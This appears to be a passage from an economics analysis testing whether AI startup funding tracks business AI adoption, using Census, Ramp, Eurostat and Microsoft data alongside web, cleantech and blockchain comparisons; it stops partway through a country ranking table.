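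Ramp also has a commercial interest in AI adoption, since it sells businesses a tool for tracking their AI bills and its research brings it press coverage. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) compares four data series on which AI developers businesses use. It finds that the differences remaining after adjusting for definitions run in the direction one would predict from each publisher's finances. This is evidence about market shares among AI companies, not the overall adoption rate, but there is no obvious reason why the overall rate would be unaffected. In *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, Ramp says the share of businesses using AI is "rapidly approaching 100%", but at the past year's pace its own index would take more than three and a half years to get there.

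The main strength of the Census approach is its sample. The Bureau starts from a register of nearly all employers and chooses firms at random within each state and industry, so the published rate is an estimate for the whole country, with errors that researchers can at least discuss. Its question also covers free tools and AI built into other software. Kharazian reports that a Census economist who worked on the survey opposed his improvement because it meant starting the series again and losing the ability to track adoption from 2023 on. The economist had a point for comparisons with funding, which need a long and consistent series, because a question that misses the same kinds of use every time can still show growth.

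### How much adopters use AI

By 2026 Ramp had shifted its focus from adoption to intensity, which it measures as a firm's AI spending per employee. In September 2026 the median firm that paid for AI spent $15.70 per employee per month, less than the price of a typical chatbot subscription. Among the top 1 percent of paying firms, the median was $9,567.53, about 600 times as much. An adoption rate doesn't capture this difference because it counts each paying firm once, however much the firm spends.

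These figures change quickly. When Ramp launched the measure earlier in 2026, the median was $11.38 and the top 1 percent figure was $7,449. They also change after publication, as funding totals do. In *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, Ramp discussed why AI spending had fallen in August, and raised its July figure for the top 1 percent from about $7,400 to $8,000 because late transactions had arrived. Ramp's current August figure for the same group is $8,568, so the August fall may have been an effect of late data.

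Spending is also a poor measure of usage when prices change. AI developers charge many business customers by the token, a fragment of a word that a model reads or writes. Among firms that use Ramp's tracking tool, token use rose 37.1 percent between late September and late October 2026, but spending on tokens rose only 8.9 percent because prices fell.

Surveys measure the intensity of AI use by the time people spend on it. In the Atlanta Fed's survey, 35 percent of executives said they used AI for up to an hour a week, and 29 percent said they used it for one to five hours. This light use is consistent with the small amount that the median firm pays for AI.

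### Which measure to use

The Census survey since November 2025 is the best available measure of the level of AI adoption among US firms, though it probably misses a good deal of informal use. The executive survey is useful as an upper limit on how many workers have AI at their workplace, which is how Allen recommends using it.

Changes in adoption over time are harder to measure. The old Census series used the same question from September 2023 to September 2025, so researchers can compare it with funding over that period but need to treat later data as a separate series. Ramp's index has no such break, but the number of businesses in it has grown from about 50,000 to more than 85,000, and some of the index's rise could come from new customers who already used AI when they joined. Europe has only four readings, too few to test anything about timing.

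Eurostat's figures can be used to compare EU countries because firms there face the same definition of AI use. They shouldn't be ranked together with the US Census figures. The survey by Yotzov and colleagues comes closest to a common measure for the US and Europe, but it covers only four countries, too few to rank by AI startup funding.

Measures that give very different adoption rates can still rank industries similarly. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) scores large listed companies on what their annual reports disclose about AI, and across industries its scores have a correlation of 0.76 with the old Census series. Ramp and the Census Bureau both rank information first and finance near the top, but they disagree further down. Ramp finds higher adoption in manufacturing (60.9 percent) than in health care (42.5 percent), while the Census survey at the end of 2025 found about 12 percent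 in manufacturing and about 21 percent in health care. A claim that funding predicts adoption by industry should therefore hold on at least two measures.

Comparing individual firms requires records that follow each firm from month to month. Ramp has such records, and it can also split its customers by whether they have raised venture capital. Spending is a better measure than the adoption rate for checking whether investors were right about demand, because an AI startup's sales depend on how much its customers pay as well as on how many there are.

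## Funding and adoption compared over time

AI funding halved in the two years before 2023. That period is a harder test of the proxy than the years since, when funding and adoption have both risen. The table shows the OECD's world total for AI venture funding at its peak, at its low point two years later and in the latest year, with Eurostat's EU adoption rate beside each figure.

| Year | AI venture funding, world | EU firms using AI | Funding per point of adoption |
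|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $257.3 billion | 7.7% | $33.4 billion |
| 2023 | $123.6 billion | 8.1% | $15.3 billion |
| 2025 | $258.7 billion | 20.0% | $12.9 billion |

Funding was almost the same in 2021 and 2025, but adoption was 2.6 times as high in 2025. A linear formula that predicts adoption from funding alone therefore cannot fit both years. The best-fitting line through the three data points gives 13.9 percent adoption for both years, which is six percentage points too high for 2021 and six too low for 2025.

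World AI funding is arguably a better match for European adoption rates than European funding is, because European firms buy many of their AI tools from American startups. TelecomTalk reported a figure of 8 billion dollars for Europe in 2023, and the OECD puts AI venture investment in the EU at 15.8 billion in 2025. If the two are comparable, European funding roughly doubled, as the world total did. These figures cover only the recovery, though.

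### What the slump would have suggested in 2023

AI startup funding fell by 52 percent between 2021 and 2023, while the EU adoption rate rose by only 0.4 points. Funding alone might have suggested that businesses were losing interest in AI, which was close to the truth in 2023 but badly wrong as a forecast, because the adoption rate rose by 11.9 points over the next two years.

The slump in AI funding was mainly part of a general retreat from startups after the pandemic boom. Total venture investment exceeded 800 billion dollars in 2021, so AI's share was at most 32 percent that year, and it was still 30 percent in 2022. About a tenth of the fall in AI funding came from health care, drugs and biotechnology, where investment in AI firms dropped from 25 billion dollars in 2021 to about 12 billion in 2023. A drug-discovery startup's failure to raise money has little bearing on whether other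 businesses, such as accounting firms, use chatbots.

Unlike total AI funding, funding for generative AI correctly pointed to growth in adoption, rising from 2.8 billion dollars in 2022 to 15.3 billion in 2023. But it was 12 percent of AI funding at the time, and choosing it as a proxy required already knowing that businesses would adopt that kind of AI.

### Quarter by quarter since 2025

Quarterly funding figures can be matched more closely by date with adoption figures. Crunchbase first put AI funding for the third quarter of 2025 at $45 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI drives 38% surge in global venture capital funding* (2025). Its total for the first quarter of 2026 was about $242 billion, according to insights4vc's *AI Captured 80% of Global Venture Funding*. In the second quarter, AI received more than 70 percent of the $205 billion in global venture funding, according to Riley's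 *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half* (2026). In the third quarter, it received $102 billion.

The table adds US funding because both adoption measures are American. PitchBook and NVCA counted $355.9 billion of AI investment in the first half of 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *PitchBook* (2026). Subtracting the first-quarter figure from the half-year figure gives a rough second-quarter total, and subtracting the half-year figure from the nine-month figure gives a rough third-quarter total. The Census Bureau's rate for each quarter is from the last survey period that ended in that quarter.

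| Quarter | AI funding, world (Crunchbase) | AI funding, US (PitchBook) | US firms using AI (Census Bureau) | Ramp customers paying for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | $45 billion | not compared | 9.7%, old question | 43.9% |
| January to March 2026 | $242 billion | $237 billion | 19.1% | 50.4% |
| April to June 2026 | over $143 billion | about $119 billion | 21.7% | 56% in July |
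| July to September 2026 | $102 billion | about $71 billion | 23.8% | 55.9% |

Ramp's figures come from its *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025) and *Spring 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026) and, for July, from TechInformed. Ramp changed its method in 2026, but the change seems not to matter much here, since the September 2025 figure is 43.8 percent in the current series and 43.9 percent in the old one.

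World AI funding rose to more than five times its earlier level in two quarters, then fell 58 percent in the next two. US funding fell 70 percent between the first and third quarters of 2026. Over those six months, the Census adoption rate rose from 19.1 to 23.8 percent, a relative increase of about 25 percent. Neither adoption measure had a similar spike.

The value of b, in points of adoption per billion dollars, therefore depends entirely on which quarters one compares:

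| Period compared | Change in world AI funding | Change in Ramp's rate | Implied b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 to first quarter of 2026 | +$197 billion | +6.5 points | +0.033 |
| First to third quarter of 2026 | −$140 billion | +5.5 points | −0.039 |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | +$57 billion | +12.0 points | +0.21 |

The sign of b changes within six months, and its value for the whole year is six times its value for the first half. An analyst who estimated b in the spring and applied it in the autumn would have expected Ramp's rate to fall to about 46 percent, but it was 55.9 percent. Using the Census rate and US funding for the first to third quarters of 2026 gives a b of −0.028, so a better geographical match doesn't help.

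Few people would forecast from a single quarter of funding data, and yearly totals are smoother. A round can close just before or just after a quarter ends, and Anthropic alone raised 65 billion dollars in the second quarter, almost a third of all venture money in the world.

### Three readings and a correlation of 0.9999

AI startup funding works best as a proxy for adoption when Crunchbase's yearly totals, reported by TechBriefly, are compared with responses to the Census Bureau's original question. That question kept the same wording from September 2023 to September 2025. Allen reports that the adoption rate grew by 3.9 percentage points in the year to September 2025, which implies a rate of about 5.8 percent in September 2024.

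| Year | AI funding, world | US firms using AI in September | Rise since the previous September |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $65 billion | 3.7% | |
| 2024 | $114 billion | 5.8% | 2.1 points |
| 2025 | $211 billion | 9.7% | 3.9 points |

The value of b is fairly steady, at 0.043 for the first interval and 0.040 for the second. The correlation between the two series is 0.9999, where 1 would be a perfect straight line.

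That correlation is much weaker evidence than it looks. Two series have a high correlation when they are above their own averages at the same times and below them at the same times. Any two series that grow throughout a period will both start below average and end above it, even if they are unrelated. The calendar year (2023, 2024, 2025) has a correlation of 0.985 with the adoption rate, even though it does not measure AI use.

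Correlating the changes instead of the levels would be a fairer test, but three readings give only two changes. A correlation calculated from two pairs of numbers is always 1 or −1, unless the two changes in either series are equal.

A better check is to apply the rule to a year that was not used to estimate it. Crunchbase's AI totals for the first three quarters of 2026 add up to at least 487 billion dollars, 276 billion more than in all of 2025. With b at 0.041, adoption should have risen by at least 11 points. Kent Applied's table has the Census rate rising from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 23.8 percent on 20 September 2026. That pace of nearly 8 points a year is well short of 11, even though the Census Bureau now counts nearly twice as many users because it asks a broader question.

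### Does funding lead adoption?

Startups need time to turn money into products and customers, so the more reasonable claim is that funding leads adoption by a year or two. A test of this claim should compare one year's funding with the later rise in the adoption rate, because funding is a yearly flow and the adoption rate is a stock.

The American figures fit this claim well at first. Funding of $65 billion in 2023 preceded a 2.1-point rise in adoption in the year to September 2024, and $114 billion in 2024 preceded a 3.9-point rise the year after. These are increases of 0.032 and 0.034 points per billion dollars. At that ratio, the $211 billion of 2025 should have led to a 7-point rise by September 2026, and the measured pace was nearly 8. This is the strongest support for funding as a proxy in these comparisons.

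This agreement may not support the rule, because the ratio comes from answers to the old question, while the rise was measured with the new one. If the new question inflated the rise in the same proportion as the level, the old question would have shown a rise of only about 4 points, and the rule would have greatly overestimated it. Since the Census Bureau never asked both questions at once, it is unclear how much of the agreement is due to the rewording.

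The rule also fails for the only completed boom. The OECD's funding total for 2021 would imply that adoption rose by more than 8 percentage points over the following year, but in September 2023 only 3.7 percent of US firms reported using AI. The OECD counts AI companies more broadly than Crunchbase does, but even if its total were 60 billion dollars lower, the implied rise would be more than 6 points. In Europe, adoption rose 0.4 points by 2023 after the high funding of 2021, but rose 5.4 points in 2024 and 6.5 in 2025 after the low funding of 2023.

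A lag of three or four years between funding and adoption could explain why European adoption jumped in 2024 and 2025, after the funding boom of 2021. But the funding slump of 2023 should then have slowed adoption in 2026, or should do so soon, and US adoption showed no sign of slowing by autumn 2026. Much of the 2021 money went to driverless vehicles and drug research, so it probably paid for a different sort of AI. Excluding the boom and slump for that reason, however, would remove the only downturn in the data and test the proxy only on years when both funding and adoption rose.

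These data are not enough to estimate the length of the lag, because that requires turning points in both series. AI funding peaked in 2021, fell to a low in 2023 and peaked again in early 2026, but official adoption rates have kept rising, at varying speeds. Each year of assumed lag also leaves one less year of data to match, and Eurostat has published only four readings.

The adoption rate in Ramp's monthly index paused once, at 45 percent in November 2025. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* says a marked improvement in AI models had driven the rapid rise of 2025, and that the pause came when this effect wore off. By March the rate was above 50 percent.

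Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Board, describe a similar order of events in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*. They write that widely used technologies usually become more capable and cheaper before firms broadly adopt and invest in them, and that measurable productivity gains come later. On this view, adoption and investment both respond to better and cheaper technology, and there is no particular reason for one to precede the other by a fixed interval. Funding could still be a usable proxy if the two responded in constant proportion, but the quarterly figures suggest that they don't.

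The 2027 Census data will give a clearer test of whether funding leads adoption. If the ratio estimated from 2023 and 2024 holds, funding in 2026 implies that the Census adoption rate will rise by at least 16 percentage points in the year to September 2027, to about 40 percent. If adoption keeps its current pace, the rate will be about 32 percent.

### Leaving out the giant rounds

A few companies account for many of the large swings in funding, so an obvious correction is to exclude them. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Waymo raised $188 billion in four rounds in the first quarter of 2026, according to AlgeriaTech. Without those rounds, Crunchbase's AI total for the quarter drops from $242 billion to $54 billion. KPMG's *Venture Pulse* (2026) shows the same pattern across all industries, with ten rounds supplying more than $206 billion of the quarter's $330.9 billion.

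Quarterly startup funding is almost flat without rounds of a billion dollars or more. The first quarter had 14 such rounds. Subtracting the four largest, and at least a billion dollars for each of the other ten, leaves at most 107 billion dollars for all other startups in every industry. In the second quarter, Crunchbase counted 16 such rounds worth 108.6 billion, which leaves about 96 billion. In the third quarter, 27 such rounds took around a third of the total, according to International Business Times, which leaves about 106 billion.

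The rest of the venture market took in roughly 100 billion dollars a quarter, while the Census adoption rate rose by one to three percentage points a quarter. This is consistent with a steady flow of money producing a steady flow of new users, which is far more plausible than the relationship implied by the raw totals. It is a weak test, though, because a flat series fits any steady growth and a constant would fit equally well. The funding figures also include biotechnology and other non-AI sectors, because the published breakdowns don't separate AI within the smaller rounds.

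Excluding mega deals made AI funding a worse match for adoption in 2025. In Crunchbase's data, AI funding rose 28 percent without those deals and 85 percent with them, while the Census adoption rate rose by about two thirds. Excluding mega deals also discards most of the money. GamesBeat's *1st half of 2026 breaks VC records* notes that Anthropic's $30 billion round was larger than all US deals under $100 million in the first quarter combined, so at least 89 percent of that quarter's US venture funding came from deals of $100 million or more.

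Counting only early rounds makes more sense, because early money pays for products that customers may buy a year or two later. Early-stage funding is also less volatile. Across all industries, it grew 36 percent in the year to the fourth quarter of 2025, according to TechRound. In the year to the first quarter of 2026, it grew 41 percent while late-stage funding grew 205 percent, according to Digital Applied (2026). Ramp's adoption rate grew 28 percent in the year to September 2026, so the growth rates of early-stage funding and adoption are at least of the same order.

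Early-stage funding, like total funding, did not follow adoption over the longer period. The OECD finds that early-stage deals have made up about a quarter of the value of AI venture investment for a decade, with a dip in 2021. A quarter of the total is about $31 billion in 2023 and $65 billion in 2025, and early-stage funding in 2021 was somewhat below $64 billion. It therefore fell sharply between 2021 and 2023 while European adoption rose slowly, and it was about as high in 2021 as in 2025. The number of deals is not a better proxy. Dominguez (2026), in *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%*, reports that it fell during a period in which every measure of adoption rose, although deals reported late will probably make the fall smaller.

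### Asking firms what they plan

A simpler way to look ahead is to ask firms what they expect. The Census Bureau's survey asks whether a firm has used AI in the past two weeks and whether it expects to use it within six months. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a July 2026 working paper by US Bureau of Economic Analysis economists Tina Highfill and Jon Samuels, uses the surveys from 2023 to 2026 to compare the share of businesses in each industry that expected to use AI with the share that reported using it six months later.

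Firms' expectations of their AI use were on average within 2 percentage points of actual use, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, but accuracy varied greatly between industries. Firms were too optimistic at first. In the third quarter of 2023, their answers implied that the share using AI would grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14 percent, TechInformed reports. Adoption then briefly exceeded expectations. By the fourth quarter of 2025, more than 20 percent of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 percent were using it in the second quarter of 2026. Firms in professional services and finance still underestimated the growth in their own AI use.

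Highfill and Samuels describe this as a learning curve and say it will take a longer series to confirm that firms are getting better at predicting their use.

An average error of 2 percentage points is large relative to the changes being forecast. Under the old question, the national rate never rose by much more than 2 points in half a year, so a forecaster who always predicted no change would have been nearly as accurate. The 2023 forecast missed by only about half a point because the rate was under 4 percent, but firms had expected nearly twice the growth that occurred.

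The period after the rewording is a better test of firms' plans because adoption was rising faster. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that between November 2025 and January 2026, 18 percent of firms used AI and 22 percent expected to be using it within six months. Adoption averaged 21.1 percent in the six surveys taken exactly half a year later. Firms' plans were therefore about one point too high, while a forecast of no change would have been about three points too low.

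Businesses' next predictions were too low. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that no more than about 23 percent of businesses expected to use AI within six months in any survey between mid-December and early May. The share using AI reached 24.6 percent by 4 October. The forecasts made in early April, after the paper's data end, were therefore off by at least 1.5 percentage points, which weakens the idea that firms have learned to predict their own use.

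Matching totals can also hide mistakes by individual firms. If 22 out of 100 firms plan to use AI, but ten of them never do and nine others start unexpectedly, 21 percent end up using it, close to the forecast. Highfill and Samuels compare industry shares, so their results concern the accuracy of firms' plans in aggregate, not the reliability of any one firm's answer.

Highfill and Samuels also examined whether AI delivered what early adopters wanted. They compared the reasons firms gave in a 2019 survey for using AI between 2016 and 2018 with later data on each industry's output and inputs. Industries where firms wanted to expand their range of goods or services had relatively faster productivity growth. Highfill and Samuels found no statistically significant fall in labour's contribution to output growth in industries where firms wanted to automate labour. The industry data are coarse,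 and Highfill and Samuels call the link between motives and outcomes murky.

Firms' stated plans are clearly better than funding for forecasting adoption six months ahead. They are already a percentage of firms, so nobody has to estimate b, and they moved by a few points while AI funding rose fivefold and then fell by more than half. But they miss whatever the adoption survey misses, and they reach only six months ahead. Investors who back a new company are betting on sales several years away, and the Census Bureau doesn't ask firms about plans that far ahead.

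## What happened with earlier technologies

The Census Bureau has asked firms about AI for only three years, which is less time than many startups need to turn an investment into sales. The web and clean energy have each been through a complete boom and bust in venture funding, and yearly figures on their use cover the whole period. Blockchain also attracted a lot of money, but few businesses adopted it.

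### The web

US venture investment in Internet-related companies rose from $11.4 billion in 1998 to $79.4 billion in 2000, according to Science and Engineering Indicators' *U.S. venture capital investment, by industry and Internet-related* (2008). By 2003 it had fallen 89 percent. The table shows this investment alongside the share of retail sales made online, from the U.S. Census Bureau's *E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales*.

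| Year | Internet-related venture investment, US | Online share of US retail sales, last quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | $41.7 billion | 0.6% |
| 2000 | $79.4 billion | 1.0% |
| 2001 | $25.6 billion | 1.2% |
| 2003 | $8.6 billion | 1.9% |
| 2006 | $9.9 billion | 3.1% |

A rule based on funding at the peak would have greatly underestimated the online share in 2003. Funding looked like a good proxy at the peak because it rose 90 percent between 1999 and 2000, while the online share rose by two thirds. Fitting A = a + bF to those two years, where A is the online share and F is funding, gives a b of about 0.011 percentage points per billion dollars. For the end of 2003, the same rule gives an online share of 0.25 percent, less than a seventh of the actual figure.

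A better estimate of b would not have fixed the forecast, because any positive b implies that use falls when funding falls, and the online share did not fall in any quarter until 2020. In January 2003, the National Venture Capital Association's *Venture Capital Investing Flat in Q4* (2003) reported that investment in 2002 had finished at its 1998 level. As a measure of use, that figure would have implied that the web had lost four years of growth.

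Using cumulative funding helps only a little, even though it should suit a stock like adoption better. If none of the funding since 1994 loses its effect, the cumulative total rises 50 percent between 2000 and 2006, while the online share triples. If a fifth of the existing total loses its effect each year (an assumed rate), the total peaks in 2001 and is 42 percent lower by 2006.

Investors were right that shopping would move online, but the online share of retail sales did not reach 10 percent until early 2019. Venture funding of all US companies was nearly 105 billion dollars in 2000 and 58.8 billion in 2015 (Fortune, 2016), while the online share was seven times as high in 2015 as in 2000.

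Retail sales are an imperfect measure of business use. According to the U.S. Census Bureau, 94 percent of e-commerce in 2000 was between businesses, and wholesalers made 7.7 percent of their sales online. Some of those sales went through electronic data interchange, a way of exchanging orders that predates the web. The Bureau also found that manufacturers' online shipments fell 4 percent in 2001, then rose 3.8 percent in 2002 while their total shipments fell. Estimates of use therefore depend heavily on the measure, but neither measure fell by anything close to 89 percent.

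Internet funding was as hard to define in the early 2000s as AI funding is now. Internet-related companies took 40 to 44 percent of US venture money in 2003 and 2004. The share was about 13 percent under the narrower label "Internet-specific", according to *Industry, Technology, and the Global Marketplace*.

### Clean energy

Cleantech companies work on energy generation, storage, fuels and efficiency. Gaddy, Sivaram and O'Sullivan (2016), in *Venture Capital and Cleantech*, estimate that venture firms invested over 25 billion dollars in them between 2006 and 2011 and lost more than half. The table compares their yearly figures with the solar capacity installed in the United States, taken from *U.S. Solar Market Insight 2016 Year in Review* by SEIA, the solar industry's trade association.

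| Year | Cleantech venture investment | Solar capacity installed that year, US |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | $1.75 billion | 105 megawatts |
| 2008 | over $5 billion | 298 megawatts |
| 2013 | about $2 billion | 4,783 megawatts |

Funding was again a good proxy while it was rising, when cleantech funding and annual solar installations both roughly tripled. But a line drawn through the 2006 and 2008 figures predicts about 120 megawatts of installations for 2013, one fortieth of the actual total. Funding and annual installations are both flows, so the usual mismatch between a flow and a stock cannot explain the error. Cleantech funding also paid for things other than solar, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

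Counting startups would have led to the same mistake. According to the nonprofit Clean Energy Trust, investors gave first funding rounds to 16 cleantech companies in 2006, over 100 in 2008 and barely 25 a year from 2009.

Much of the explanation is that the startups benefited from high solar panel prices, while buyers benefited from low ones. Companies such as Solyndra and Nanosolar were developing thin-film panels to replace conventional silicon ones. Chinese factories then flooded the market with cheap silicon panels, which ruined the startups but made solar power a better purchase for buyers. The fall in prices helped make b negative for several years.

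Investor returns were no better a guide to adoption. Gaddy and colleagues followed cleantech companies that raised a Series A between 2006 and 2011. Developers of new materials, chemicals and processes returned a sixth of the money invested in them, while software companies returned about three and a half times what investors put in. Companies that financed the building of solar farms and similar projects were the closest to actual use, but they returned only a quarter. These estimates are rough because they assume the first investors held a 12 percent stake and treat most companies that went three years without raising money or being sold as worthless.

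Estimates of the timing of the bust in cleantech venture funding differ. Gaddy and colleagues report that funding peaked in 2008 and stayed near 2 billion dollars a year from 2013. The think tank Brookings put funding at 5.2 billion dollars in 2016, about 30 percent below 2011.

van den Heuvel and Popp (2022), in *The Role of Venture Capital and Governments in Clean Energy*, asked why the money left. Gaddy and colleagues had blamed the high cost and slow pace of energy hardware, together with thin margins and a shortage of large companies willing to buy startups. Van den Heuvel and Popp tested the first part of that account on 149,358 US startups founded between 2000 and 2020. Digital energy companies needed about half as much capital as other clean energy companies, so they should have kept doing well. They did for a while, but those that raised a Series A after 2013 fared as badly as the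 rest of the sector.

Among biotech startups founded from 2010 to 2016, those with a Series A were 36 percentage points more likely than the others to be sold or go public. In clean energy the advantage was 3 points for ordinary companies and 12 for digital ones, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. This is evidence against the idea that a shortage of capital held clean energy back. If it had, the few startups that did get venture money should have done unusually well.

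Van den Heuvel and Popp think clean energy funding fell mainly because expected demand was weak. They tested this using the January 2010 election in which the Republican Scott Brown unexpectedly won the late Ted Kennedy's Senate seat, which made a national climate law very unlikely. They compared funding just before and after the election, using other sectors as a control, and found that lower expected demand significantly reduced investors' willingness to fund clean energy.

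This is good evidence that investors respond to the demand they expect, which is the idea behind the proxy. But it also shows a weakness in the proxy, because solar installations rose fivefold between 2009 and 2011, just as investors were losing confidence. That growth is hard to reconcile with "weak demand" unless the phrase means weak demand for what the startups were selling. Buyers wanted solar power, but they could get it more cheaply elsewhere.

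### Blockchain

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions kept on many computers, best known as the basis of cryptocurrencies. The technology was a favourite of venture investors during the boom of 2021. That year 0.3 percent of Canadian businesses used it, compared with 2.0 percent for 3D printing, 3.7 percent for AI and 45.3 percent for cloud computing, according to Statistics Canada's *Information and communication technologies used by businesses, Canada, 2021*.

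Statistics Canada's *Survey of Advanced Technology, 2022* (2023), which sampled just over 13,300 enterprises, found that 0.7 percent used blockchain and 3.1 percent used AI. The two surveys cover different firms, so the higher blockchain figure is not evidence of growth. Very few businesses used blockchain in either survey.

Anyone who used funding to gauge business adoption here would have overestimated it. Funding may have been less misleading about consumer adoption, since many of the funded companies served people trading cryptocurrency. This case is weaker evidence than the other two because it measures use at only two points in time, not over a whole cycle.

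Like blockchain, AI was not in common use in Canada in 2021, and it was reasonable to group the two. By 2023, 7 percent of businesses with five or more employees used AI, according to Insurance Portal's report on the later round of the 2021 survey. Low adoption during a funding boom can therefore be followed by either wider use or continued low use.

### Following technologies through job advertisements

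Three cases are a small sample, and people remember booms partly because they ended badly. In *The Diffusion of New Technologies*, Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2024) study 1,286 technologies, though not their funding. They searched about three million US patents for two-word phrases that appeared in influential patents but not in a large sample of pre-1970 English. They then used the section headings of Wikipedia pages to separate technologies from other new terms, such as names of diseases or management ideas.

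They date each technology by its "emergence year", the first year in which the citation-weighted number of patents mentioning it reaches 100 and is followed by five years of growth of at least 10 percent a year. By this definition, machine learning emerged in 1994, 18 years before the OECD's series on AI funding begins. A technology's "pioneer locations" are the cities that together produced at least half of its patents in its first ten years. For machine learning, these are New York, Seattle, San Jose and San Francisco.

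Kalyani and colleagues then searched roughly 200 million online job advertisements from 2010 to 2019 and found 51 million that mentioned one of the technologies. For each technology, city and year they calculated

normalised share = city's share of the technology's advertisements ÷ city's share of all advertisements

A technology that had spread evenly would have a value of 1 in every city. The measure of concentration is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of these values divided by their mean, so an even spread would give 0.

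Technologies begin in only a few places. Silicon Valley and the corridor from Boston to Washington account for 56 percent of the pioneer locations of the technologies that company executives discuss most. Jobs then spread slowly to other places. Their concentration falls each year by about 1.85 percent of its starting value, which implies 54 years to an even spread. Another version of the estimate implies 82 years. Both figures are extrapolated from ten years of advertisements, so the evidence supports little more than a rough estimate of many decades.

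The most important finding for the funding proxy is that jobs using a technology spread about two and a half times as fast as jobs developing or producing it. Kalyani and colleagues separated the two kinds of job by looking for words such as "research" or "to design" near the technology's name in job advertisements. A manual check found that this sorting was right only 63 to 68 percent of the time. Random errors would tend to blur the difference, so the true gap is probably wider. Venture money mostly pays for development, which stays near where the technology originated for decades while use spreads elsewhere.

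Job advertisements also miss some adoption. A firm that gives its existing staff a chatbot doesn't need to advertise for anyone, and employers stop mentioning a technology once it becomes ordinary. The half-century is how long jobs take to spread evenly across cities, and most firms could adopt a technology long before that.

### Whether AI would repeat the pattern

Startup funding most consistently fails as a proxy by missing growth in adoption. Adoption kept growing after funding fell in the crash of 2000, in the cleantech bust, and in the AI slump of 2023, after which EU adoption of AI more than doubled. In all three cases, funding fell partly because money became scarce or a group of startups failed, and customers could still buy from other suppliers.

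Cases where funding surged but adoption didn't follow, as with blockchain, are harder to count. Nobody collects long data series on technologies that businesses ignored, so there were probably more such cases than the records suggest. AI may include some, such as self-driving vehicles.

The lag between funding and use differed too much between solar power and online retail to predict the lag for AI. Solar installations took off within about three years of the funding peak. Online retail had no similar surge and gained a few tenths of a percentage point a year for nearly two decades. Both cases fit Perez's sequence, in which a financial boom comes before wide use, but that sequence doesn't specify how long the lag lasts.

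AI seems to be spreading faster than online shopping did. The share of US firms using AI rose from 3.7 to 9.7 percent in two years, while online retail took from early 2009 to the third quarter of 2018 to grow from 3.8 to 9.7 percent of retail sales. But this comparison overstates AI's relative speed, because a firm counts as a user after trying a chatbot once, while the retail series measures dollars spent. AI's spread would look much slower if measured by spending, since the median paying firm on Ramp spends so little on it.

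The most important difference is who supplies the product. American solar startups competed with the factories whose panels people bought, so their collapse did not interrupt supply. OpenAI and Anthropic have raised much of the AI money and also run the tools that many firms use. If their funding fell sharply, they might raise prices or cut free services, and some customers would stop using the tools. A drop in funding could therefore be a better sign of falling AI use than it was for the web or solar, at least until customers switched to established vendors or open models.

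On prices, however, AI looks a lot like solar. Among Ramp's customers, token use has recently grown much faster than spending on tokens. Lower prices encourage use but reduce AI companies' revenue per task. If prices fall far enough to frighten investors, AI funding could collapse in the same years that adoption grows fastest.

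## Funding and adoption compared across countries and industries

Funding has been a poor guide to yearly changes in adoption, but it could still show which countries or industries use AI most. Ranking them is easier because it doesn't require knowing a or b in the rule A = a + bF.

American companies raised $194 billion of AI venture capital in 2025, 75 percent of the world total, according to the OECD. Companies in the EU raised $15.8 billion, or 6 percent, and those in China and the United Kingdom raised just under $14 billion each, or 5 percent. Companies in all other countries raised about $21 billion combined. The United States raised about $570 per person, roughly 16 times the EU's figure of about $35.

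The US and the EU differ much less in AI adoption than in AI startup funding. In 2025, 20 percent of EU firms with at least 10 employees used AI, and at the end of the year 18 percent of US firms of all sizes did. The two surveys are too different to show which side is ahead, but they would be unlikely to produce such similar rates if American firms were far ahead.

### Measuring use in many countries

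The widest comparison of countries comes from Microsoft, which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who have used a generative AI product. Microsoft starts with anonymised records of activity on more than a billion Windows devices, according to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). It then adjusts the estimate for other operating systems, phones and internet access. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, applied the method to 147 economies and found that use correlates strongly with GDP.

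Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) ranks the United Arab Emirates first, with 70.1 percent of people using generative AI. Singapore follows with 63.4 percent, then Norway, Ireland and France with 48 to 49 percent each. The United States is 21st with 31.3 percent. Its share rose to 33.0 percent in the second quarter, but its rank did not change, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption 2025* had already concluded that leading in innovation and infrastructure does not by itself bring broad use.

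These figures include students and people using chatbots at home, so they don't measure the share of firms that use AI. Ireland, for example, is fourth in Microsoft's ranking, but only 20.2 percent of its enterprises used AI in 2025, almost exactly the EU average. The estimates are less certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China, where Microsoft's coverage is limited, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026).

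### A rank correlation for twelve countries

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two orderings of the same countries agree:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of countries, and d is the difference between a country's places in the two orderings. ρ is 1 if the orderings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and should be near 0 if they are unrelated.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives private AI investment in 2025 for fifteen countries, using data from the firm Quid. Eleven of them are also in Microsoft's top 25 for AI adoption in the first quarter of 2026. Japan, with adoption of 22.5 percent, is the twelfth country compared. The table divides each country's investment by its 2024 population.

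| Country | AI investment per head | Rank | People using generative AI | Rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $841 | 1 | 31.3% | 10 | −9 | 81 |
| Israel | $359 | 2 | 38.1% | 6 | −4 | 16 |
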